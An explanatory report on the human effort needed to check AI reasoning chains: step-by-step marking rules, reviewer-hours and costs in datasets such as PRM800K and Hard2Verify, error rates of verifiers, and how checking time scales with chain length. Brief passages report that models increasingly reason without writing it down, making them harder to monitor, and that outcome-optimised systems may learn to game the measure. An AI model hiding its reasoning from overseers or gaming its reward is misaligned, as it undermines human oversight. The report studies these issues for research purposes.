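# How much human effort it takes to verify long AI reasoning chains

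## What a person checks in an AI's reasoning, and how effort is counted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps leading from the problem to the conclusion are called a reasoning chain. A chain may be ten lines of school algebra, a hundred-page proof, a computer program or an argument drawn from many documents. Before anyone relies on it, someone has to decide whether to accept it. For difficult material that person is an expert, and the main resource the decision requires is the expert's time.

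A step is the smallest piece of a chain that a reviewer judges separately, and researchers choose how large to make it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 AI solutions to hard physics questions and told the models to number their steps and put one logical operation in each. Other researchers might count a whole paragraph as one step, so step counts from different studies are hard to compare.

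### What the reviewer is handed

Sometimes the reviewer gets the text the model produces while still looking for a solution, including false starts. More often, the reviewer gets a solution written up for a reader. In other cases, the reviewer gets a finished product that has to be complete on its own, such as a program or a proof. The reviewer can also run a program, and a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language.

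Raw working is hard to mark because a false start is not necessarily a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues did not penalize a model for proposing an approach, testing it and dropping it, but they counted a false claim made along the way as an error. Although the models were told to write neat numbered steps, exploratory passages caused the most disagreement among the annotators.

Raw working can also be incomplete, since a model may do part of its reasoning without writing it down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that better base models reason better without written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems are weakening. Unwritten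 reasoning matters little when checking a proof, which can be judged from its written steps alone, but it matters a great deal to a reviewer who wants to know how the model actually reached its conclusion.

### Three checking tasks

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts mark 200 AI solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, to build a test for AI verifiers (models that judge whether steps or whole solutions are correct). They distinguish three tasks:

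- one verdict on the whole solution, which passes only if every step is right;
- finding the first error, or reporting that there is none;
- marking every step right or wrong.

Judging whether a solution is correct takes about as much effort as finding its first mistake. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that when the final answer isn't easy to check, a reviewer judges a solution by looking for its first mistake. Under the first-error rule, the reviewer stops there and marks nothing after it. A sound chain has no mistake to stop at, so the reviewer has to read all of it before accepting it, but may need only a few minutes to reject a flawed one.

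Checkers who mark every step can't stop early, and they need a rule for carried-forward errors, steps that are wrong only because they rely on an earlier wrong step. Pandit and colleagues mark these steps wrong, as a strict competition judge would. They also fail a step that uses a result without enough justification. Yeadon and colleagues accept plausible but unsupported claims, so the same chain could fail under Pandit and colleagues' rules and pass under theirs.

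Reviewers agree less when they have to be more specific. In a small pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first wrong step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a neighbouring step counted as a match.

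### A right answer through a wrong step

An outcome check compares only the final result with a known answer or a test. An equation from the mathematician Ed Barbeau, which the website Cut-the-Knot discusses in *However You Solve It*, shows what such a check can let through:

$$\frac{5(2x-6)}{7} = \frac{3(4x-12)}{2}$$

Suppose a model writes:

1. Multiply both sides by 14 to clear the fractions: 5(2x − 6) = 21(4x − 12).
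2. Expand the brackets: 10x − 30 = 84x − 252.
3. Collect terms: 222 = 74x.
4. Divide by 74: x = 3.

Step 1 is wrong. Fourteen divided by seven is two, so the left side should be 10(2x − 6). The final answer, x = 3, is still correct, so the solution passes an outcome check. Substituting 3 into the original equation doesn't expose the error either, because both sides equal zero. The error doesn't change the answer because 2x − 6 and 4x − 12 are both zero at x = 3, whatever numbers multiply them. If the 12 were a 10, the correct answer would be 75/32, about 2.34, but the same error would give 90/37, about 2.43.

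The solution fails a step check at step 1. A reviewer who follows the first-error rule stops there. A reviewer who marks every step under the strict rule marks all four wrong, including the true statement that x = 3. A reviewer who gives credit for carried-forward work marks only step 1 wrong.

Flawed reasoning tends to reach the right answer on certain types of question, where the numbers happen to suit the faulty method. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how AI tutors judge pupils' reasoning, describes pupils who work out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because "it's negative". This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which flawed reasoning reached the right answer.

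### Why anyone pays for step checks

An outcome check takes almost no effort when there is an answer key, but often there isn't one. In *Hard2Verify*, 78.5% of the items are open-ended, with no short answer to look up. Research problems are open-ended almost by definition.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of three physics benchmarks built from public sources. The auditors traced 148 of 152 cases to faults in the benchmark or the automatic grader, and four to the models.

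A wrong answer key can also spoil a step check if the checker has seen it. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI verifiers flawed solutions, each with its own wrong answer labelled as the known correct one. In 177 cases, a verifier working without a key had already identified the exact wrong step. Given the false key, the verifiers passed the flawed solution in 98 of those cases. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but it is a good reason to have them mark the steps before they see the answer.

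Of the 237 physics solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. In eight, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the answer. Only two solutions failed in the argument for the answer itself. In one of these, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that a different quantity, an amplitude, decreases. Someone who wants only the answer and has a reliable answer key therefore gains little from checking the steps of solutions like these, but the errors matter more to someone who plans to reuse the reasoning.

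Outside mathematics and physics, a step may be wrong because the source text doesn't support it. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people mark 437 chains that answer questions from supplied passages. Among the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers picked chains on which AI judges had disagreed, so the rate may well be different for ordinary chains.

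People may want to endorse the method as well as the result. A pupil who copies a solution needs its steps to be right. Engineers had to trust the James Webb Space Telescope before it had unfolded in space, and they did because they understood its modules and the deployment plan.

That last example comes from *The spectrum* (2022), in which Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argue for process supervision, which means training or grading an AI system on the quality of its steps and not only on its final result. Their first main reason is that outcome data are hard or impossible to get for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead or setting policy, so people can judge only the reasoning. The second is that if developers optimise a system for a measured outcome, gaming the measure may eventually become easier than doing the job. They concede that outcome-based training has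 mostly won in the history of machine learning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), found that the two approaches led to similar shares of wrong final answers on grade-school problems. But a model rewarded only for right answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of its right-answer solutions, against 3.8% for the best model trained on step-by-step feedback. Lightman and colleagues then collected a far larger set of human ratings of individual steps, PRM800K, and found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautioned that nobody knew how far this result would apply beyond mathematics.

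### Counting the hours

The basic unit of effort is the reviewer-hour, one hour of one qualified person's checking time. Dividing total time by the number of steps gives reviewer-minutes per step, and dividing it by the number of chains gives reviewer-hours per chain. Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of human work on 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. The total covers the first marking and three rounds of review, so these averages combine the time of several people and don't show how long one expert took to check a solution.

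For anyone who wants usable results, the more telling number is reviewer-hours per accepted chain, which also counts the time spent on chains that fail:

$$\text{hours per accepted chain} = \frac{\text{hours per chain}}{\text{share of chains accepted}}$$

One of the models in *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4, produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. If its solutions took the average two and a half hours each, the experts spent 180 hours on them, or 45 hours for every solution they could accept. A model that was right half the time would bring that down to five hours, with the reviewers working no faster. (Reviewers who stop at the first error would spend less on the failures, so the gap would narrow.)

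The cost of verification is the hours each reviewer spends, multiplied by the number of reviewers and the hourly wage. Two reviewers who each spend three hours on a proof at an assumed $100 an hour cost $600. If a study reports total hours across all reviewers, as *Hard2Verify* does, multiplying by the number of reviewers would count the same labour twice.

### Miss rates and false alarms

The number of hours a reviewer spends per chain means little without two error rates, because a reviewer could spend no time at all by accepting everything unread. The miss rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps or chains that the reviewer rejects. Accepting everything gives a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, and rejecting everything reverses the two rates.

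Real checkers can come close to these extremes. The table gives rates for whole chains, calculated from Yeadon and colleagues' results. Their collection has 107 flawed chains and 130 sound ones, and the AI verifiers had no answer key.

| Checker | Flawed chains missed | Sound chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check with a correct key | 22% | 0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% | 26% |
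| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash catches nearly every flawed chain, but only because it flags almost everything, so an expert who had to check what it flagged would save hardly any time. Pandit and colleagues saw the opposite failure on olympiad problems, where the weaker AI verifiers marked nearly every step correct. The outcome check scores well in the table and takes no expert time, but the flawed chains it misses all have a right answer and a false step, and repeating the check would not find them.

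How much work a given error rate adds depends on what happens after each error. A false alarm sends correct work back for another round of checking, which adds hours. A miss adds no hours at the time, so a careless reviewer seems efficient until someone builds on the error.

Measuring either rate also requires a reference, which is a more careful judgement of where the errors are, and that judgement is uncertain too. Yeadon and colleagues built their reference from physicists' marks and a separate debate between two AI models. The two sources agreed on whether a chain contained an error in only 79% of cases, and the lead author settled the disputes.

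## Marking a solution step by step: the procedure and the hours it takes

The best records of how much work careful marking takes come from research groups that train or test AI systems, because they need many reliably marked solutions. Their procedures are similar. Someone divides each solution into steps, writes a rule for judging a step and picks the reviewers. The reviewers mark the steps, and then other people check the marks.

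Two of these collections lie near opposite ends of the range. PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains more than a million quick judgements on solutions to MATH, a set of high-school competition problems with short answers. Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in 2025, contains 1,860 slow judgements on solutions to olympiad problems. It appeared in the proceedings of ACL, a large language technology conference, in July 2026.

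### Cutting the solution into steps

Having the model divide its own solution into steps takes no human time. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start a new line for each step. Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for exam-style proofs with a tag around every step. But the model then determines how much goes into a step. Pandit and colleagues started with 240 solutions, from three models on 80 problems, and kept 200. The ones they dropped included garbled output and proofs packed into a few long, dense steps.

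Short steps are quick to judge and show exactly where an error occurs, but some contain nothing to judge. One PRM800K solution opens with a line restating the problem and another giving a plan, and a labeller still had to read and rate both.

Another method is to leave the model's text uncut and list, for each problem, the steps that a good solution needs. In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,340 questions about images and videos. They considered it impractical to have people mark the models' reasoning at scale, because it often ran to thousands of tokens (word fragments) with no fixed structure. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the necessary steps for each question, people corrected the drafts, and an AI judge compared the reasoning of 14 models with the corrected lists. The lists average 4.17 steps, or about 5,600 steps in all. People correct each list only once,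 however many models the researchers test.

A valid solution may take a route that such a list doesn't cover. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with ProofBench, a collection of 435 AI proofs of 145 competition problems, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a seven-point marking scheme for each problem. For a problem about polynomials from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later stages. A proof with a flawed lemma (an auxiliary result) can earn five points at most.

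Two experts reviewed early drafts of these schemes and found that many gave credit just for stating a lemma, and that the points usually followed the official solution. Ma and colleagues revised their instructions to the model and told graders to use the scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist. In the end, the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Graders still have to decide how many points to give a proof the scheme didn't anticipate.

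### Writing the marking rule

A marking rule has to settle which labels a reviewer can give, where the reviewer stops and how much justification a step needs.

The PRM800K instructions asked labellers to mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also moves the solution forward. Any other step is negative. Labellers could therefore reject a correct step if its arithmetic was too hard to verify, which kept the work quick. The neutral label let Lightman and colleagues decide later how to treat correct but unhelpful steps. When scoring solutions, they counted these steps as positive because that worked best.

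Ma and colleagues prefer the 0 to 7 scale usually used at olympiads. They describe a proof from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that an expert gave six points because of a minor slip, while an AI judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" rejected it. The difference matters to someone ranking proofs or training a model. A yes or no may be enough for someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a proof, and it gives graders less to disagree about. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that partial credit is highly subjective without a clear marking scheme.

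PRM800K's labellers followed the first-error rule. This saved work and gave Lightman and colleagues a fairer comparison between training on steps and training on final results. Both kinds of feedback mark a correct solution as entirely right. For a flawed solution, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labelling later steps would have given step-based training a further advantage.

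Hard2Verify's reviewers marked every step and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error. This suits a test in which AI verifiers also have to judge every step.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much work went into marking steps after the first error. The experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. The accuracy rates that Pandit and colleagues give for AI verifiers imply that 158 of the 200 solutions had at least one wrong step. Each of those had exactly one first error, so at least 622 wrong steps, a third of all the steps, came after it. Stopping at the first error would have skipped these and any correct steps that came later. It may have saved less than a third of the hours, though, because seeing that a step depends on an earlier mistake is usually easier than finding a new one.

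The stopping rule also heavily affects the share of steps marked correct. Under the first-error rule, a flawed solution adds only one wrong step to the count, however many later steps depend on it. The share of correct steps is also a poor guide to how many solutions a reader could accept. In Hard2Verify, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 solutions, or 21%, were correct throughout. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14% of the solutions ended correctly.

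In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a suite of advanced proof problems, annotators record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error. A minor defect doesn't end the review, so annotators don't reject a sound argument over a slip. But they have to decide whether each defect is fatal, which may be harder than noticing it.

How strictly each step must be justified probably affects the effort more than any of this. If a solution used a theorem, Hard2Verify's reviewers had to confirm that all of its conditions held and that the solution stated and applied its conclusion correctly. If the solution said that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to verify that it did, which in effect meant doing the work the model had left out.

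Missing cases need their own rule because there is no written step to mark wrong. Suppose a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but its argument for the positive ones covers only whole numbers. Hard2Verify's reviewers would mark the conclusion of the positive case wrong, along with everything that depends on it. If the proof as a whole omits a case, they would mark its last step wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro left a similar gap in its solution to a problem shortlisted for the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it made a general claim but proved it for only one input.

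Other projects are more lenient. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) had judges label 5,062 AI proofs as correct or incorrect. It told them which omissions and how many mistakes a correct proof could contain, so that they wouldn't be too strict.

Researchers also have to decide what to show reviewers. PRM800K's labellers saw the final answer, which could help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. Hard2Verify's reviewers did get official solutions, with a reminder that other approaches could be valid. Open-ended olympiad problems often have no short answer to provide, and reviewers without a reference would have to solve the problem first. *AdvancedMathBench* goes further and shows annotators error analyses written by AI models, with an instruction not to trust them by default. It is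 unclear whether people can follow that instruction, since AI verifiers readily accepted false answer keys in the physics experiment.

### Choosing the reviewers

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI chose PRM800K's labellers mainly by testing them. Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call wrong. The researchers admitted only candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, they mixed another 10 to 20 pre-marked solutions into the work at random. They removed labellers whose quality slipped too far and used common mistakes to write teaching material.

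These checks took up some of the labelling. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but used only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. The rest, about a quarter of the labels, came from quality-control questions and from solutions that labellers could not finish.

A test like this is practical only when each item is quick to mark. A candidate needs a little over two hours for 30 questions at just under five minutes a solution, the time in a PRM800K sample record described below. The same test would take 45 hours at Hard2Verify's average of 90 minutes a solution. The 52 people who worked on Hard2Verify would have spent 2,340 hours on it, more than four times as long as they spent on the whole collection.

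For hard material, researchers rely on qualifications and a trial period. Pandit and colleagues found their annotators through a company called Turing, and 35 of the 52 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The researchers marked three solutions themselves, went through examples with the annotators and revised the instructions. They then spot-checked each batch of work as it came in.

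Dekoninck and colleagues approached each of their 13 judges personally. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection in their own country. Four of the more experienced judges graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, with roughly 35% graded by two judges, and the researchers used the results to settle unclear cases in the instructions. Ma and colleagues had a team of five with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a difficult American competition for undergraduates. Two of them first graded 108 proofs independently, a set a quarter the size of the finished collection, and discussed their disagreements.

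Inspecting samples of the work takes less effort than giving annotators an entrance test. Huang and colleagues checked 10% of each annotator's output. If more than 30% of the sample failed, a generous threshold, they discarded all of that person's work and had it labelled again.

### Marking, and a false start

At first, the model generated several versions of each step for PRM800K, and a labeller rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive version, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every version was negative, the labeller could write the step themselves.

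This wasted the labellers' time, although it seemed to offer many labels for each problem. The alternatives were often nearly identical. Some solutions had long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress, while others went wrong so often that they needed constant supervision. Lightman and colleagues write that labellers spent a lot of time on "long uninteresting solutions". This first phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the training set.

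In the second phase, the model wrote the whole solution in advance, and the labeller read it up to the first negative step. In this phase, 13% of solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85% in the first. The first-phase figure was high because labellers kept redirecting the model when it went wrong, and the second-phase figure was low because the researchers mostly selected persuasive solutions with wrong answers. The second phase is closer to ordinary checking, in which a reviewer accepts or rejects finished work.

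PRM800K stores the time the labeller spent on each solution. In one sample record from the second phase, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The correct answer is 40,000. The model wrote 16 steps and arrived at 320,000, which is too large to be a factor of 200,000.

The labeller rated the first two steps neutral. The third step says that

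$$200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4,$$

but both products come to 320,000. The labeller rated this step negative and didn't have to mark the other 13. The record also contains ratings of four alternative versions of the third step, three neutral and one negative. That makes seven ratings in 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds each.

The times behind that average varied somewhat, because the four alternatives were short and involved numbers the labeller had already worked through. Counting only the three steps of the solution, the time comes to about 93 seconds per step.

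Lightman and colleagues don't report an average for the whole collection, although one could be calculated from the data. If the sample were typical, the collection would have taken about 7,800 hours at 278 seconds per solution, or about 12,000 hours at 40 seconds per label. Both estimates come from a single record, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Going over the marks

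Hard2Verify put every solution through three rounds of review. PRM800K relied mainly on its quality-control questions, which can identify a careless labeller but don't correct that person's other labels. As a middle option, researchers can have a second person label some of the material too.

Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about 10% of their proofs, and the judges agreed on the verdict in 90.4% of cases. A coordinator looked into the disagreements and improved the instructions where possible. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions can't do much to prevent. A second judge can catch such errors, but only in the proofs they mark. Marking a tenth of a collection twice therefore shows how reliable the marks are but leaves most of the overlooked errors in place.

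Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their proofs to more than one expert. The scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases. When they differed by more, the experts discussed the proof and had to agree on whether it was incorrect (0 points), partly done (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). The discussion therefore focuses on differences that would change what someone does with the proof. Two experts who give it four and five points usually don't need to discuss it further.

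### What the hours add up to

Hard2Verify has the most detailed time figures. Pandit and colleagues report that a solution took an average of 90 minutes to mark and 63 minutes to review, and that the longest took up to four hours. At 153 minutes each, 200 solutions take 510 hours, which fits their total of "over 500 hours". The 63 minutes must therefore cover all three rounds of review, at about 21 minutes a round, because 63 minutes per round would bring the total to 930 hours.

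The average of two and a half hours per solution consists of an hour and a half for the first reader and about an hour for all later reviewers combined. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so the 16 minutes per step divide into roughly ten for marking and seven for review. The annotators could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and AI models.

PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution, close to Hard2Verify's nine steps, but marking Hard2Verify took 16 minutes per step, about 25 times as long as the 40 seconds in PRM800K's sample record. Repeated review accounts for a small part of the gap. Without it, Hard2Verify's marking still took about 15 times as long per step, or about six times as long when counting only the three steps of PRM800K's sample solution. The remaining difference comes from harder steps and a stricter standard of justification, but we can't tell from these two collections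 alone how much each contributes.

The Open Proof Corpus helps separate them, because it also consists largely of olympiad problems. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 13 judges worked over four weeks, but don't give their hours. If each judge had worked 40 hours a week, the total would be 2,080 hours, or about 25 minutes per proof. The real figure is probably lower, since the judges had different workloads.

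So experts may well judge an olympiad proof in less than a third of the time that Hard2Verify's first readers needed. The comparison isn't exact, because the Open Proof Corpus includes easier national competitions. Its judges also gave a single verdict with a short justification and were allowed to overlook minor omissions, while Hard2Verify's reviewers had to justify a verdict on every step. Much of the time spent on Hard2Verify seems to come from these stricter requirements, and not only from the mathematics.

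The time per proof also depends on how many solutions to the same problem a reviewer marks. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure for whole proofs, about six minutes each. Its annotators marked 48 proofs of each problem but had to understand the problem only once, whereas Hard2Verify has only two or three solutions per problem.

| Source | Item | Time per item | What the time covers |
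|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | One sample solution, seven ratings | 4.6 minutes | One labeller, stopping at the first error |
| Yang and colleagues | Proof, one verdict | About 6 minutes | Two undergraduates, and a third if they disagreed |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Competition proof, one verdict | At most about 25 minutes | Estimate that assumes full-time work; a tenth of the proofs marked twice |
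| Pandit and colleagues, marking only | Olympiad solution, every step | 90 minutes | One expert |
| Pandit and colleagues, with review | Olympiad solution, every step | 153 minutes | First marking and three rounds of review |

Most of these figures probably understate the effort of checking any given model output. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. PRM800K's labellers could give up on a problem that was taking too long, and Pandit and colleagues removed the densest solutions before marking. Someone who needs a verdict on a particular proof can't skip it for these reasons.

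### From hours to money

The papers behind these collections say little about pay. Ma and colleagues say they paid their experts fairly but don't give a rate. Converting the hours into money therefore requires assuming a wage.

At $100 an hour, Hard2Verify's 510 hours would cost $51,000, which is $255 per solution or about $27 per step. A single marking without review would cost $150 per solution. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct, so the work took about 12 hours, or $1,200, for each fully correct solution. At $50 an hour, the dollar amounts halve.

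PRM800K's labellers could be less specialised. At an assumed $25 an hour, a 40-second rating costs about 28 cents. The dataset has more than a million ratings, so if the sample record is roughly typical, the whole collection cost between $200,000 and $300,000, about four to six times as much as Hard2Verify.

These sums cover only the reviewers' time. Hard2Verify's averages for marking and review already account for the whole reported total, so that total can include almost none of the time spent on the pilot, writing the guidelines or the researchers' own spot-checks. Those hours, and any fee Turing charged on top of wages, would raise the cost.

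## How checking time grows with the length of the chain

Hard2Verify's solutions average nine steps, and their first readers took about ten minutes per step. At that pace, reading a 100-step chain once takes 17 hours, and reading a 1,000-step chain once takes 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. These estimates use the simplest model of checking time, which assumes that every step takes equally long and that the reviewer reads each one exactly once, so the time is proportional to the number of steps, n.

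Real reviewers can take less time than this because they can stop when they find a mistake. They can also take more, because they may need several readings to be as sure of a long chain as of a short one, and because they have more earlier steps to look back at late in a long chain.

### Stopping at the first error

Suppose that every step has the same probability e of being wrong, whatever came before it, and that the reviewer notices every error. The reviewer certainly reads step 1, reads step 2 only if step 1 was right (probability 1 − e), reads step 3 with probability (1 − e)², and so on. Adding these up gives

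$$\text{expected steps read} = 1 + (1-e) + \dots + (1-e)^{n-1} = \frac{1-(1-e)^n}{e}$$

With an error rate of 2%, the reviewer reads on average about 9 steps of a 10-step chain, 43 steps of a 100-step chain and 50 steps of a 1,000-step chain. The average cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate, which is 50 here, so a very long chain takes hardly more reading to reject than a moderately long one. But the reviewer has to read every step of a correct chain, however long it is.

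The table adds a second error rate, 0.2%, and the number of steps the reviewer reads for every chain that passes.

| Steps in chain | Error rate per step | Chains without an error | Steps read per chain | Steps read per accepted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 82% | 9 | 11 |
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 43 | 327 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2 in a billion | 50 | 30 billion |
| 10 | 0.2% | 98% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 82% | 91 | 111 |
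| 1,000 | 0.2% | 14% | 432 | 3,200 |

Checking can therefore take longer when models improve. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the reading per 100-step chain doubles, and the reading per 1,000-step chain increases almost ninefold, because fewer chains fail early. A manager who budgets a fixed number of hours per chain will run over, but the checking time per accepted chain falls.

The figure of 30 billion steps for one proof assumes that the model starts over after every rejection. If it instead repairs only the faulty step and the reviewer continues from there, each step needs 1/(1 − e) readings on average, so a 1,000-step chain with a 2% error rate takes about 1,020 readings. This works only if the repair leaves the earlier steps intact. If it changes a definition near the beginning, the reviewer could have to start again.

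Errors in real solutions don't occur at a constant rate. Pandit and colleagues found that models tend to begin olympiad solutions correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so the reviewer reads further than the formula predicts. Reviewers also overlook errors and read on. If they miss a quarter of them, the average number of steps read in a 100-step chain with a 2% error rate per step rises from 43 to 52.

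The same arithmetic applies to AI verifiers that check a chain in order. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares the cost of labelling records of AI systems at work, describes a pipeline that calls a model once per step until it finds the decisive error. The pipeline therefore costs more to run when the error comes later in the chain.

### Holding the assurance fixed

One careful reading leaves more errors in a long chain than in a short one, simply because the long chain had more to begin with. A chain of n steps contains n·e errors on average. If each reader misses a share m of them, and k people read the whole chain independently, the average number left is

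$$\text{surviving errors} = n \cdot e \cdot m^k$$

This example uses an error rate of 2% per step, an assumed miss rate of 25% per reading, and a user who will tolerate an average of 0.05 surviving errors, or about one flawed chain in twenty. A 10-step chain starts with an average of 0.2 errors, and one reading reduces that to 0.05. A 100-step chain starts with two errors and needs three readings, and a 1,000-step chain starts with 20 and needs five. The total reading is 10, 300 and 5,000 steps, so a chain 100 times longer takes 500 times the reading. At ten minutes per step, checking takes less than two hours for the shortest chain, 50 hours for the middle one and 833 hours for the longest.

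The number of readings grows slowly, with the logarithm of the chain's length. Part of the factor of 500 comes from rounding up to whole readings, and without rounding it would be about 430. Nearly all of the extra checking time comes from the length of the text, and the repeated readings multiply that time by five.

It may be better to read more carefully than to read more often. If a slower reading halves the miss rate to 12.5%, the 1,000-step chain needs three readings instead of five. This saves time as long as each slower reading takes less than two-thirds longer than a normal one.

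These numbers are optimistic, because the formula treats the readers' misses as independent, so that a second reader is just as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. But some errors are harder to see than others, and people with the same training may share a wrong belief about a theorem. Suppose that every reader misses the same tenth of all errors, and each reader misses a sixth of the rest. Each still misses 25% overall. But in the 100-step chain, the errors that every reader misses average 0.2, so more readings can't bring the total down to the target of 0.05. In the 1,000-step chain, an average of two errors remain however many people read it. Once only these errors are left, another reader of the same kind won't help, but a numerical test or a specialist from another field might.

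### Looking back at earlier steps

Step 80 of a proof may use an inequality from step 12 and a definition from step 3. The reviewer then has to confirm that both really provide what step 80 needs. If any step may depend on any earlier one, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A chain of 10 steps has 45 pairs of steps, a chain of 100 has 4,950, and a chain of 1,000 has 499,500. At an assumed ten seconds per pair, checking every pair would take about 8 minutes, 14 hours and 1,400 hours respectively.

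Those figures are upper limits, because most steps rely on only a few earlier results. If those results are named in the text, the reviewer can check only them, and the number of links to check grows roughly in proportion to the chain's length. Checking time grows quadratically when they aren't named and the reviewer has to search the earlier steps for them.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that automates this search. To find a step's premises, it gives a language model everything before that step, so the total amount of text the model reads grows with the square of the chain's length. In a survey the team ran before building the tool, four of nine experienced users had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself.

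*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) hints that following connections between steps is harder than judging single steps. Three annotators independently inspected each step in long runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching the web or running commands. Their agreement on whether a step was wrong was 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on what became of an error later in the run was lower, at 0.378.

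### What slows the growth

Reusable lemmas shorten the text itself. If a proof needs the same 20-step argument in ten places, proving it once as a lemma reduces the total from 200 steps to about 30, made up of the 20-step proof and ten short checks that the lemma's conditions hold.

Dividing a chain into modules limits how far back the reviewer has to look. If 1,000 steps fall into 20 modules of 50, and each module passes on only one stated result, there are 24,500 pairs of steps within modules and 190 pairs of modules. That is about a twentieth of the 499,500 pairs in the undivided chain. But the saving depends on nothing else passing between modules, such as an assumption that holds in one and fails unnoticed in the next, and someone has to check for that too.

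Deleting dead ends also helps, especially with raw working. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators found 27% of the sections in such working redundant. Removing 27% of a chain cuts the amount to read by the same share and the number of possible pairs by almost half.

A finished write-up can be shorter still. *Eureka* (2026), a report on a public service that writes formal proofs in the language Lean, compares the length of all the text the model generated with that of the file it delivered. The ratio ranged from 16 to 1 on one set of problems to 88 to 1 on olympiad problems. This indicates how much more text a person would face in the full record than in the final proof, but it doesn't translate directly into reviewer-hours because a computer checks the steps in these files.

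Dead ends may harm the solution as well as lengthen it. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer each of several hundred mathematics and science questions 16 times. Among attempts at the same question, shorter ones were generally more likely to reach the right answer. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than length did. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers cut failed branches out of incorrect attempts, so a bad idea may still influence a model after the model drops it.

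A reviewer who can choose between several attempts therefore has some reason to start with the shortest, which takes less time to read and, for a given question, is probably no worse. But Feng and colleagues judged only final answers, and a solution can be short because it leaves out the justification.

### How people annotated long raw working

DeltaBench, a collection by He and colleagues, has 1,236 chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, three models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The average chain is 4,418 tokens long, and the longest is 13,246.

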